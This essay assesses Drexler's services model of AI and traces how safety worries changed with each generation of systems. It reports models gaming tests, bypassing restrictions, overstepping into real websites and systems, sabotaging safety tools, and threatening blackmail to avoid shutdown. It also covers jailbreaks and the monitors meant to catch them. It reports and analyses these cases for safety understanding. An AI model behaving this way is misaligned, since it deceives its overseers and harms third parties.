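Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, accepted much of this. He expected services to replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. But he objected that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and that weak ones are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent.

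He used his own essay as an example. To write it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise that impression as he went, and draw on varied background knowledge. It is hard to see how separate services could do the understanding and the writing. People also use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need the same faculties, it may be cheaper to build one system that has them, and cheaper still if that system can learn new tasks without retraining.

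A coordinator of services for a large project would need broad knowledge, the ability to plan and perhaps years of continuous operation, which would make it look much like the agent that Drexler wanted to avoid. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the coordinator into bounded services as well. This would work only if the divided coordinator performed about as well as an undivided one. Dividing a system into parts is also not enough to make it safe, because one could call each lobe of a human brain a service.

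Shah had evidence that integrated systems tend to outperform structured ones. In end-to-end training, developers train one network on a whole task, from raw input to final output, instead of connecting parts that people designed. By 2019 this approach had produced better results in computer vision and language, and it seemed to be doing so in robotics. Shah agreed that structured collections of services would come first because they need less computing power, but he expected integrated systems to replace them, task by task, as computing power and data increased.

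Drexler answered by email that the supposed efficiency of unified agents was "an illusion of simplicity". If a system can do both chemistry and law, the machinery for both must be in it somewhere, and putting that machinery in an opaque box only hides it. He was right, but this doesn't really answer Shah. End-to-end training is attractive because developers can get complicated machinery without having to design or understand it.

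A reader of Shah's summary suggested an arrangement somewhere between the two. A single language model could support a translator, several text classifiers and a keyboard's auto-correction, and errors from all of them could be used to improve the shared model. Shah broadly agreed, but thought the model's internal representations would become harder for people to interpret as training adapted them to its many uses.

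### Time to prepare

Drexler's reassurance depended partly on his expectation that superintelligent services would exist before superintelligent agents. In the interval, people could use the services to build strong defences without a hostile agent trying to stop them, which he called "unopposed preparation". By the time a superintelligent agent appeared, the world would already be able to contain it.

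The computer scientist Wei Dai asked where this interval would come from. As soon as the services existed, somebody could connect one that makes plans to one that carries them out, and give both access to the internet. Agents would then appear at almost the same time as the services.

Shah suggested, on Drexler's behalf, that an agent assembled in this way would not be much more capable than the services everyone else had. Dai replied that if this were true, ordinary policing would be enough and Drexler would not have needed to discuss special defences. Shah then argued, on his own behalf, that existing training methods produced systems that optimised over limited periods, and nobody knew how to use them to get very long-range planning, so that ability might come late. But Drexler's model included services for strategic planning. Dai imagined asking one of these services for a way to cure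 cancer, after somebody in a hurry had removed the features that made its plans suitable for human review. The resulting plan might include deceiving anyone likely to interfere.

Shah thought this danger would be easier to deal with because it would be in the plan, which people could read, rather than in the planner's goals. He admitted he couldn't say exactly why that made such a difference. By the end, both men regarded the length of the interval as a crux, and Shah granted that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to persuade everyone.

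Dai also worried that risky services could arrive years before the ones meant to manage the risks. A service that predicts how a new technology will disrupt society has few past cases to learn from and probably needs broad reasoning ability, while one that solves narrow technical problems needs much less.

Dai's criticism weakens Drexler's optimism more than the other two do, because a reader can accept everything Drexler said about research, tasks and services and still doubt that anyone will get time to prepare. Dai's objection is itself path dependent, since it concerns the order in which capabilities arrive.

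### What language models changed

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report came out. In 2023, Drexler thought his general picture of AI development had fitted the facts quite well, although he had not anticipated anything like language models.

Drexler's clearest failure was his forecast of specialised systems. He had expected different systems to provide different services, but conceded in 2023 that one language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He had also argued that a unified system would have to be forbiddingly complex, and he admitted that language models weakened that argument significantly, though not decisively. Ngo and Shah had been more accurate on this point. Pretraining on text gave a model abilities that many services need, so it made sense to train a model for them once and then adapt it. Drexler's remaining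 point was that a general model is easy to specialise through further training or instructions.

A related forecast, that broadly capable systems would coordinate narrower ones, has partly come true. AI products now commonly combine a model with other software, and developers also run agents in teams, where some plan or check and others carry out the plan. Drexler cites the spread of such compound systems as support for his framework, and he wrote in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, in 2025 that even being a generalist was becoming a specialised role. But the members of a team may all be copies of one model with different instructions, in which case they are likely to share its faults. This matters because Drexler relied on differences between services, and on their competing roles, to prevent them from colluding.

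Whether agents turned out to be optional depends on what counts as an agent. If an agent is a general system that plans and acts over many steps, Drexler underestimated how easy agents would be to build and how much people would want them. In 2023 he accepted that language models had made general agents more accessible than he had thought and that companies would probably develop them, but he still knew of no persuasive argument that they were worth more than a well-organised set of services. In *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, an otherwise admiring guide, Cotton-Barratt notes that Drexler says little about the circumstances in which people would want agents.

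The forecast has done better so far if an agent means a system with open-ended goals of its own. Most commercial agents take on a job and stop when it is done. Drexler describes this as organising "task-focused behavior rather than autonomous goal-pursuit". That fairly describes how people use the products, but it is less reassuring than his translation example. A translation program can't run a company however one words the request, whereas a general agent can accept an open-ended assignment as easily as a bounded one. Drexler noted in 2023 that the right prompt could get a language model to propose plans for world conquest. The limits now come largely from the instructions and from whatever character the model acquired in training.

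The separation of learning from competence has mostly held. Developers still train a model and then release it with fixed weights. Even Noeri, a company trying to build models that keep learning on the job, describes most of today's AI as "trained once and then frozen". However, Shah pointed out in 2019 that a system with access to an external memory could keep planning and learning after training. Agents that keep notes fit his description. An agent might spend the morning working out how a company's software is organised, then use its notes to modify the software in the afternoon, while its weights stay the same. Testing before release can't cover everything such an agent will later learn.

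Drexler also made a forecast about hardware. He estimated that a computer performing $10^{15}$ operations a second, which was already affordable for many organisations, could match or exceed the human brain's capacity for many tasks. One of his examples was Deep Speech 2, a program from the Chinese company Baidu that recognised speech about as well as people did and needed roughly $10^{9}$ operations a second. The computer could run a million copies of it. If recognising speech takes up about a thousandth of the brain, the brain has room for only a thousand equivalents, and the computer comes out ahead by a factor of a thousand:

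$$\frac{10^{15}/10^{9}}{1/10^{-3}}=\frac{10^{6}}{10^{3}}=10^{3}$$

Across all his examples, Drexler settled on a more cautious ratio of about ten or more. In 2023 he thought language models strengthened the case, because they extended the comparison from speech and vision to more obviously intellectual work. Nobody can check the ratio itself, because nobody knows what fraction of a brain any of these tasks requires. The practical expectation that broadly capable software would work faster than people when it arrived has held for tasks such as drafting text and writing code.

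### How much AI research AI now does

Drexler's argument centred on the forecast that AI would take over AI research bit by bit and speed it up. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervised this work. The estimate rests on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it is better evidence of a steep rise than of the exact share.

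A large share of the work doesn't translate directly into speed. If AI makes a fraction $p$ of the work $k$ times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job speeds up by

$$S=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/k}$$

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers first applied to computers. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and AI makes that half eight times faster. Their research as a whole then goes only about 1.8 times faster, and even instantaneous coding could do no more than double the pace. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of Claude's code has become the slowest step at Anthropic. In a discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, one participant said that faster coding lets a team test many more ideas but doesn't make good ideas more common.

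People's impressions of how much AI helps them are not very reliable either. In May 2026 METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its assessment of these risks, because the sample was small, the questions were poorly worded, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't think AI had yet doubled the speed.

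A small METR team then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's records on computing, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies have given it access to their models.

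The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI, though it thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the contributions add up, the models would be improving at about 1.2 times their earlier rate without that help.

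These numbers are uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's overall range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Lorica reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. Most of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is getting harder in general.

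Even so, the estimates support Drexler's forecast. AI is doing a growing share of AI research, the research is going faster, and the help from AI is probably a large part of the reason. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but this falls far short of showing that each generation will double the speed of the next. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

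The acceleration has also happened without a machine that rewrites itself. Anthropic's staff use one finished version of Claude to help develop another. Anthropic describes this as AI building the next version of itself, whereas Drexler sees no breakthrough to self-improvement and asks "where is the self?" His distinction still matters in practice, because developers can test a finished model before they use it. But he had expected the work to be spread over many specialised tools. When a single model does much of it, an undetected fault in that model is more likely to affect its successor.

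Drexler's forecast about human oversight is more doubtful. He argued that oversight need not slow basic research, because people could guide and monitor it from outside without taking part in every step. At Anthropic, people still take part, and the delay in code review gives the company a reason to reduce their role. Nobody has yet shown that outside monitoring would be an adequate substitute for their participation. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", given how uncertain the company is about alignment, meaning whether its models will have the aims it intends.

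It is too early to judge whether people will keep making the important decisions. According to The Decoder's summary, Anthropic has described three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, AI makes research much more efficient while people continue to direct it, so a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or more. In the third, AI systems handle their own improvement entirely. Anthropic placed itself on the second path, and Drexler also expected people to stay in charge.

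The forecast of a period of unopposed preparation now looks doubtful. It depended on strong services existing for some time before strong general agents, but today the same models provide both. A company that buys access to a better model to find software faults can also run that model as an agent. No one has built superintelligent systems of either kind, so an interval between the two could still occur. Drexler now puts more weight on plans made in advance. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* proposes that analysts work out defensive strategies before political leaders want them, so that governments could change course late and use AI to build the defences quickly. Governments would still need an interval in which to do this, though a shorter one.

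## How each generation of AI systems changed the risks under study

Safety researchers have changed their main worries several times as new kinds of AI system came into use. One explanation is that each kind of system brings its own dangers, as Drexler's claim about risks would predict. Another is that the dangers stay much the same, and researchers study whichever ones they can measure in current systems. The systems' behavior is better evidence on this question than a list of research topics, which can't settle it.

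### The machine that takes instructions literally

Before any program could follow instructions in ordinary English, writers worried that a future one would follow them too literally. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, told a story about a person who wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building. A genie grants the wish by throwing her out of it. The person hadn't specified that she should be alive and unburned, and adding those conditions would still leave out many others. Yudkowsky thought a complete list would be finite but very long.

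Matthew Barnett's 2023 essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* collects several examples of this kind. One comes from a 2017 talk by Nate Soares, also of MIRI, who used the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. The expected-utility formula shows why a machine might do the same. Suppose the broom's utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, and after several trips the broom is 99 per cent sure that the cauldron is full. One more bucket would make it 99.9 per cent sure, so it compares

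$$EU(\text{stop})=0.99,\qquad EU(\text{pour})=0.999$$

and keeps pouring. If the utility function also subtracted 0.1 for a wet floor, pouring would score only 0.899 and the broom would stop. But Mickey cares about many things besides the floor, and the broom ignores any that he leaves out.

These were thought experiments, since no program of the time could understand such a request. MIRI's proposed safeguard was equally abstract. In its 2017 research agenda, MIRI pointed out that nobody can write down a rule for recognising cats, but people can build a program that learns to recognise them, and suggested that a machine might learn what people want in a similar way.

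When Drexler presented his ideas at DeepMind in 2017, Shane Legg, one of the company's founders, objected to the usual assumption "that we have superintelligence without common sense". Drexler agreed that this was odd, because machines can learn by reading and watching video as well as by trial and error. He predicted that developers would build models of human approval. Such a model would predict from a description of an action whether people would mind it, and whether they would agree with one another. Companies would want this ability anyway, if only to sell things or sway voters. A system making plans could consult the model before acting, though the model itself would not be an agent.

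### Whether knowing human values is enough

Language models turned out to be fairly good at this kind of prediction, and Barnett argued that MIRI should therefore see alignment as easier than it once did. His argument concerns what MIRI called value identification, or giving a machine an explicit function that separates good outcomes from bad ones. OpenAI's GPT-4 already answered ethical questions sensibly, and it usually did what people meant rather than what they literally wrote. Barnett expected programmers would soon be able to describe an outcome to a later model, ask whether it was good, and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's.

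Barnett's argument relies on people being able to ask an AI about human values and read its answer. An AI could understand human values perfectly and still be no use as a source of them, because it might lie or say nothing. Barnett claimed that MIRI had described two difficulties, stating the right goal and getting a machine to pursue it, and that stating the goal had turned out to be easier than MIRI expected. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected advanced AI to misunderstand people.

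Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He saw the difficulty as getting something so complicated into the machine's preferences. A con artist, for example, may know exactly what his victim values without caring about it. Another critic pointed out that a program that phones a stranger to ask what is good would also be short and easy to write, but would not solve the problem. Barnett's side answered that the stranger would know nothing about the decision, whereas a language model built into a planning system could have access to the system's knowledge and all of its reasoning.

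Both sides accepted that the timing had been a surprise. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues admitted that neither of them had expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-4 before it could match people at science in general. Barnett guessed that this was why MIRI had thought goals so hard to specify. If machines understood language only just before they became superintelligent, nobody would have time to use that understanding for safety. The order in which abilities arrived therefore mattered. But a commenter on MIRI's side called the arrival of AI through deep learning a huge setback, because deep learning is so opaque, and considered the central role of language models only a small improvement.

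Barnett seems right that the genie's mistake has become unlikely, at least for everyday requests. His argument leaves open whether a model will act on what it knows, and the evidence on that came from later systems.

### Misread pictures and a boat that never finished

The image-recognition networks that spread after 2012 took no actions, so researchers did not worry that they would cause physical damage. The networks could instead be fooled by adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors. In a well-known demonstration from 2014, Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues at Google began with a photograph that a network labelled a panda with 57.7 per cent confidence. They shifted the pixels by amounts too small to see, in whichever direction increased the network's error. The network then labelled the picture a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. The usual safeguard was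 to add such pictures to the training data with the correct labels.

This became a large field of research, but *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2020) questioned how much of it concerned plausible threats. Many of the attacks could arise only in contrived situations and required strong assumptions about what an attacker knew and could do.

The badly stated goal returned with reinforcement learning, this time in working software. After DeepMind's programs learned to play Atari games, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out five problems that researchers could already study by experiment. They illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

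- It knocks over a vase because going round takes longer (negative side effects).
- It switches off its own vision so that it never finds any mess (reward hacking).
- It can't ask people about every object, so it throws out a lost phone along with the sweet wrappers (scalable oversight).
- It tries out a new way of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket (unsafe exploration).
- It takes habits that were harmless in the office to a factory, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

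Amodei and colleagues argued from where the technology was heading rather than from superintelligence, which they thought led to imprecise speculation. A speech recogniser that only gives people an output can do limited harm, but a reinforcement learner affects its surroundings and learns from the results. Some of the five problems make sense only for such a system. Others, such as side effects, become much more likely as the surroundings get more complicated.

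The best-known example is in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei published at OpenAI in December 2016. They had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives players points for hitting targets along the course. They used those points as the reward, assuming that an agent collecting them would also finish the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there indefinitely. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course, yet it scored about 20 per cent more on average than human players.

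For side effects, one proposed safeguard was to subtract a penalty for disturbing things:

$$R' = R-\lambda\, d(s_t,b_t)$$

Here $R$ is the reward for the task, $s_t$ is the state of the office at time $t$, $b_t$ is the state to compare it with, $d$ measures how much the two states differ, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If $b_t$ is the office as it was in the morning, the robot has a reason to undo everyone else's changes too. For example, if a colleague moves a chair, the robot loses points until it puts the chair back.

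Amodei and colleagues suggested comparing the office with how it would look if the robot had done nothing. The chair would have moved anyway, so the robot loses no points for it. But doing nothing can also cause harm, for example if the robot stops while carrying a heavy box. The choice of distance measure $d$ is also a problem, because it could determine whether a spinning fan counts as a constant feature of the room or a constant change.

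"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" considered penalising an agent's influence over its surroundings, but found that a standard measure of influence gives strange results. A button that cuts off power to a million homes counts as a single bit of influence, because the agent can only press it or not. An agent penalised for its influence might also smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later.

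Penalties like these never became a standard part of training commercial models. Developers made more progress by having people judge a model's behaviour and training the model on those judgements.

### Flattery and dangerous questions

Chatbots answer almost anyone about almost anything, so users became a source of danger. Much of the safety work on language models has concerned jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests its developers trained it to refuse. For example, a user might ask for a nerve agent recipe as part of a story.

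Anthropic tested a safeguard against jailbreaks in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). It trained separate models to screen users' prompts and Claude's replies, using examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. In a test of 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts, 86 per cent worked on Claude alone and 4.4 per cent worked with screening. Screening also increased the cost of running the model by about 24 per cent.

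Concern about weapons shaped company policy as well as software. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) noted that, until then, the company's safety policy had been triggered mainly by the risk of serious misuse by people. New ways of using a model can weaken protections against misuse. In February 2026, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more open to misuse when they operated a computer through its graphical interface. In some tests, the models knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons.

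Chatbots also flatter people, which researchers call sycophancy. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that praised poor ideas and encouraged users' doubts and anger. The company began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Its checks before release hadn't included a test for sycophancy, so it promised to add one.

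The flattering chatbot went wrong in much the same way as the boat. OpenAI wanted helpful answers and rewarded users' approval as a sign of them, but the model could also get approval by pleasing people. Reward hacking therefore persisted after the move from games to language. It also became harder to notice, because a flattering answer can look like a good one, whereas a burning boat going in circles does not look like it is racing.

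### The return of reward hacking

Reasoning models brought back a more obvious kind of reward hacking. When a program checks the answers during training, a model can sometimes pass the check without solving the problem.

METR repeatedly found this kind of cheating when it tested OpenAI's o3 in June 2025. In one task, the model was supposed to make a program run faster, but it rewrote the timer so that any program would appear fast. On a set of tasks where models could see the code that scored them, o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts, or about 30 per cent. On a larger set where they generally couldn't see it, o3 cheated in 8 of 1,087. When METR asked o3 ten times whether the user had intended this kind of cheating, it answered no every time.

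That result bears on the dispute between Barnett and Yudkowsky. It shows that a model can correctly report what people want, as Barnett said, and still disregard it. It doesn't show that o3 has settled preferences opposed to human ones, since training may have strengthened whatever raised the score on this type of task.

In early 2025, the nonprofit Palisade Research compared two generations of language models. It asked them to beat a powerful chess program and let them use the computer running the game. The reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 sometimes edited the file that recorded the position of the pieces to give themselves a winning position. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which hadn't had the same reasoning training, tried this only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work.

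Developers were slow to treat such cheating as a major danger. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* covered only actions that could contribute to a catastrophe, and left out sycophancy and test-hardcoding, in which a model writes code to pass particular tests instead of solving the problem. A November 2025 experiment gave Anthropic reason to take cheating more seriously. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, a model trained in coding environments began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had taught it to do so. When Anthropic later assessed Claude Mythos Preview, it did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals, but had seen it willing to take misaligned actions to complete its tasks.

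The obvious safeguard is to design tests that a model can't pass without doing the task. Developers also read models' chains of thought for signs of cheating, which works only as long as the models write down what they are doing.

### Agents on real websites

An AI agent that works around an obstacle can affect people other than its users. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described Claude models doing this on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. The models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in their web-fetching tool.

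One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing an automated exercise in which it had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a tip saying that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions." The website marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

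The designers left an action off their list of forbidden ones, which resembles the gap in a wish made to a genie. But a language model has plenty of information about why false reports to the police are wrong. If the model didn't apply that knowledge, adding forms to the list would help with forms but not with the next action the designers forget.

Anthropic called most of the October cases "persistence", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. This complicates Drexler's argument that training for efficiency would remove unwanted behaviour from systems with bounded tasks. Getting round a blocked web page may be an agent's quickest way to finish, even if the agent has no long-term goal.

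Anthropic said that the October cases had minimal effects and were much less severe than some earlier incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet.

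A different problem arose when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left real internet access on, as it normally did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Both sets of exercises ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its generally released models, so these rates can't be applied to ordinary use.

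Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents, but it had missed a group of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The wider search found no further incidents as serious as the four Anthropic already knew about.

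The safeguards introduced for AI agents mostly limit what a system can access and record what it does. Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches unwanted behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company is also changing its training, since a classifier can stop an action without making the model less likely to try it.

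### How attention moved

Two reviews have measured what safety researchers studied. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues searched an archive of about 111,000 documents on AI from 1970 to 2017, of which about 11,000 were research and the rest mostly news. They looked for terms belonging to 14 kinds of technique, such as neural networks, and 10 kinds of system, such as agents and conversational programs. They then repeated the analysis on the roughly 21,000 documents that mentioned safety, including about 1,500 research papers.

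Safety research followed AI research by roughly five years. Work on representing knowledge in symbols and reasoning from it peaked in the mid-1980s in AI as a whole, but in the early 1990s among papers that mentioned safety. Agents became prominent in the late 1990s and peaked in the safety literature in the early 2000s. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues concluded that researchers consider safety in reaction to what is already popular and neglect less popular approaches. The dates of the peaks are imprecise because they come from counting matching words in a small number of papers, but the delay appeared for several techniques and systems.

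Journalists were no better at predicting which AI systems would raise concern. In the last two years of the data, conversational systems appeared less often in news articles that mentioned safety than in AI coverage generally. Five years later, ChatGPT made them a central public concern.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mainly peer-reviewed papers published by November 2023. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training examples and corrupted images. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, a category that includes proofs about utility-maximising agents and arguments about human extinction. The review understates interest in abstract agents because it left out internet forums, where much of that discussion took place. But it shows that most academic safety research was about making existing classifiers and reinforcement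 learners more reliable.

*Concrete Problems* probably helped bring this about. According to *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), it popularised AI safety in the academic literature by choosing problems that researchers could test on the systems they had. Company research has been just as close to current technology. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found only two papers on alternatives to deep learning that might be safer by design.

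The delay seems to have become much shorter since 2017. METR reported on o3's cheating within about two months of the model's release, and Anthropic published the Philadelphia case less than three months after it happened. Companies still react to problems after they appear, but they do it faster. They now test their own models and can read what the models did, so they don't have to wait for an academic field to form.

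### Old predictions that came back

Palisade's chess experiment tested older models and reasoning models at the same time, on the same task and with the same opportunity to cheat. Only the reasoning models cheated unprompted. Reward hacking therefore seems to have become more common, not just easier to measure, and the timing fits the growth of reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check.

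This doesn't quite prove that the training path was responsible, because the reasoning models were also more capable. Someone who expects the same dangers on every path could argue that any sufficiently capable system looks for shortcuts, and that reinforcement learning was only how developers happened to reach that level of capability. Deciding between these explanations would require equally capable models with different training. The change in the systems is real under either explanation.

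Omohundro predicted in 2008 that a capable machine would try to preserve itself by resisting people who tried to switch it off. Researchers had little chance to test this on early chatbots, which could only talk. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave 16 models control of an email account at a fictional company. Each model learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs, and several other companies' models did so at similar rates.

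Anthropic later came to believe that this behaviour, which looks like a success for the abstract theory, originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and intent on its own survival, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If so, people's fears about AI became part of the training data and helped produce the behaviour they feared. A chess robot that was not trained on text would have no such stories to imitate. Gulf News also reports Anthropic's claim that newer models no longer behave this way, which suggests that further training can remove the tendency, at least in situations like the test. This doesn't refute Omohundro, who was describing machines far better at planning than these models.

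Measurement still strongly influences which dangers get attention, partly because researchers want it to. Anthropic says it collects cases of agents altering records or hiding code changes because it wants to find "concrete anchor points for otherwise-abstract threat models", so that developers can measure similar failures and build safeguards against them. This approach is sensible, but it favours dangers that current models can demonstrate.

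New risks don't make the old ones obsolete. According to *From bits to atoms* (2026), engineers first worried about faults in industrial robots, then about how hard a robot working beside people might hit them, and now about how robots with learned behaviour will act. All three remain active concerns. AI agents have accumulated problems in the same way. A web page can carry hidden instructions meant to fool them, much as altered pixels fooled image networks, and they can also flatter their users and cheat on tests. *Bridging Today and the Future of Humanity* (2024) presents AI safety as a field whose focus shifts with each technological era, but the history of robotics suggests that accumulation is a better description.

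When a predicted danger fails to appear, the strength of that evidence depends on whether the systems of the time could have shown it. Chatbots in 2023 rarely tampered with tests, but few had received much training that rewarded passing tests, so their good behaviour was weak evidence about later models. The prediction that AI would take instructions too literally has been tested much better, since people give language models incomplete instructions millions of times a day. The models usually infer what was meant.

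## What developers can learn from earlier, weaker systems

OpenAI's boat-racing agent was hacking its reward more than eight years before METR found o3 doing the same, so o3's developers had ample opportunity to learn about the problem in advance. Drexler argued more generally, in section 35 of his 2019 report, that developers will reach advanced AI by way of similar but simpler systems and will learn a great deal about safety as they go. If we assume they will face an advanced system with only today's knowledge, we will therefore probably overstate the risk.

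Drexler argued that we can count on knowledge nobody has yet, because the kind of thing people will learn is easier to predict than the specific findings. In 1920, nobody could have said why airliners would crash in the 1950s, but it was safe to expect that engineers would know far more by then about why aircraft crash.

His examples come from three technologies. Low-power nuclear chain reactions preceded nuclear explosions, partly by design and partly because there was no other practical way to develop a bomb. (The first reactor, in Chicago in December 1942, produced about half a watt, and the first bomb test came two and a half years later.) Small aircraft crashed before large ones did, although everyone tried to prevent crashes. Image-recognition programs succeeded and failed first on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where errors were harmless, then on ImageNet's photographs,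 and later in self-driving cars, where errors can kill people.

By the same reasoning, Drexler argued that a technology that could produce an enormously surprising ability will already have produced lesser but still impressive surprises, so developers will have learned to expect them. Researchers also look for such abilities. They were delighted when DeepMind's Atari program learned to bounce the ball behind the wall of bricks in *Breakout*, and they studied how it did so.

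This argument depends on four conditions. AI has to improve gradually enough for people to study weaker systems before stronger ones arrive. The weaker systems' failures have to be visible, and the lessons from them have to hold for stronger systems. Developers then have to act on those lessons.

### Whether progress is gradual

The best evidence on the pace of progress comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, the highest score has risen in a nearly straight line, by about 14 points a year. Models without reasoning training had gained about 6 points a year. From o1 in December 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, no new record beat the previous one by more than 3.2 points, which is the kind of progress that Drexler's argument depends on.

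In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described as above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Epoch's trend line gives about 168 for that week, with a 90 per cent prediction interval of 164 to 174. At the usual rate, the extra 6 points would have taken

$$\frac{6}{14}\approx 0.43\text{ years},$$

or about five months. The comparison is rough because Epoch's scores shift slightly as it adds new results. A model that arrives five months early is hardly a break with the past, but there may be more of them if, as METR found, AI is speeding up its own development.

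Progress has been gradual, but its pace has also increased, by 90 per cent from April 2024 according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Drexler's argument requires time as well as small steps, because people have to notice a failure, understand it and test a remedy. If the pace doubled again, they would have six months to learn from a 14-point gain that recently took a year.

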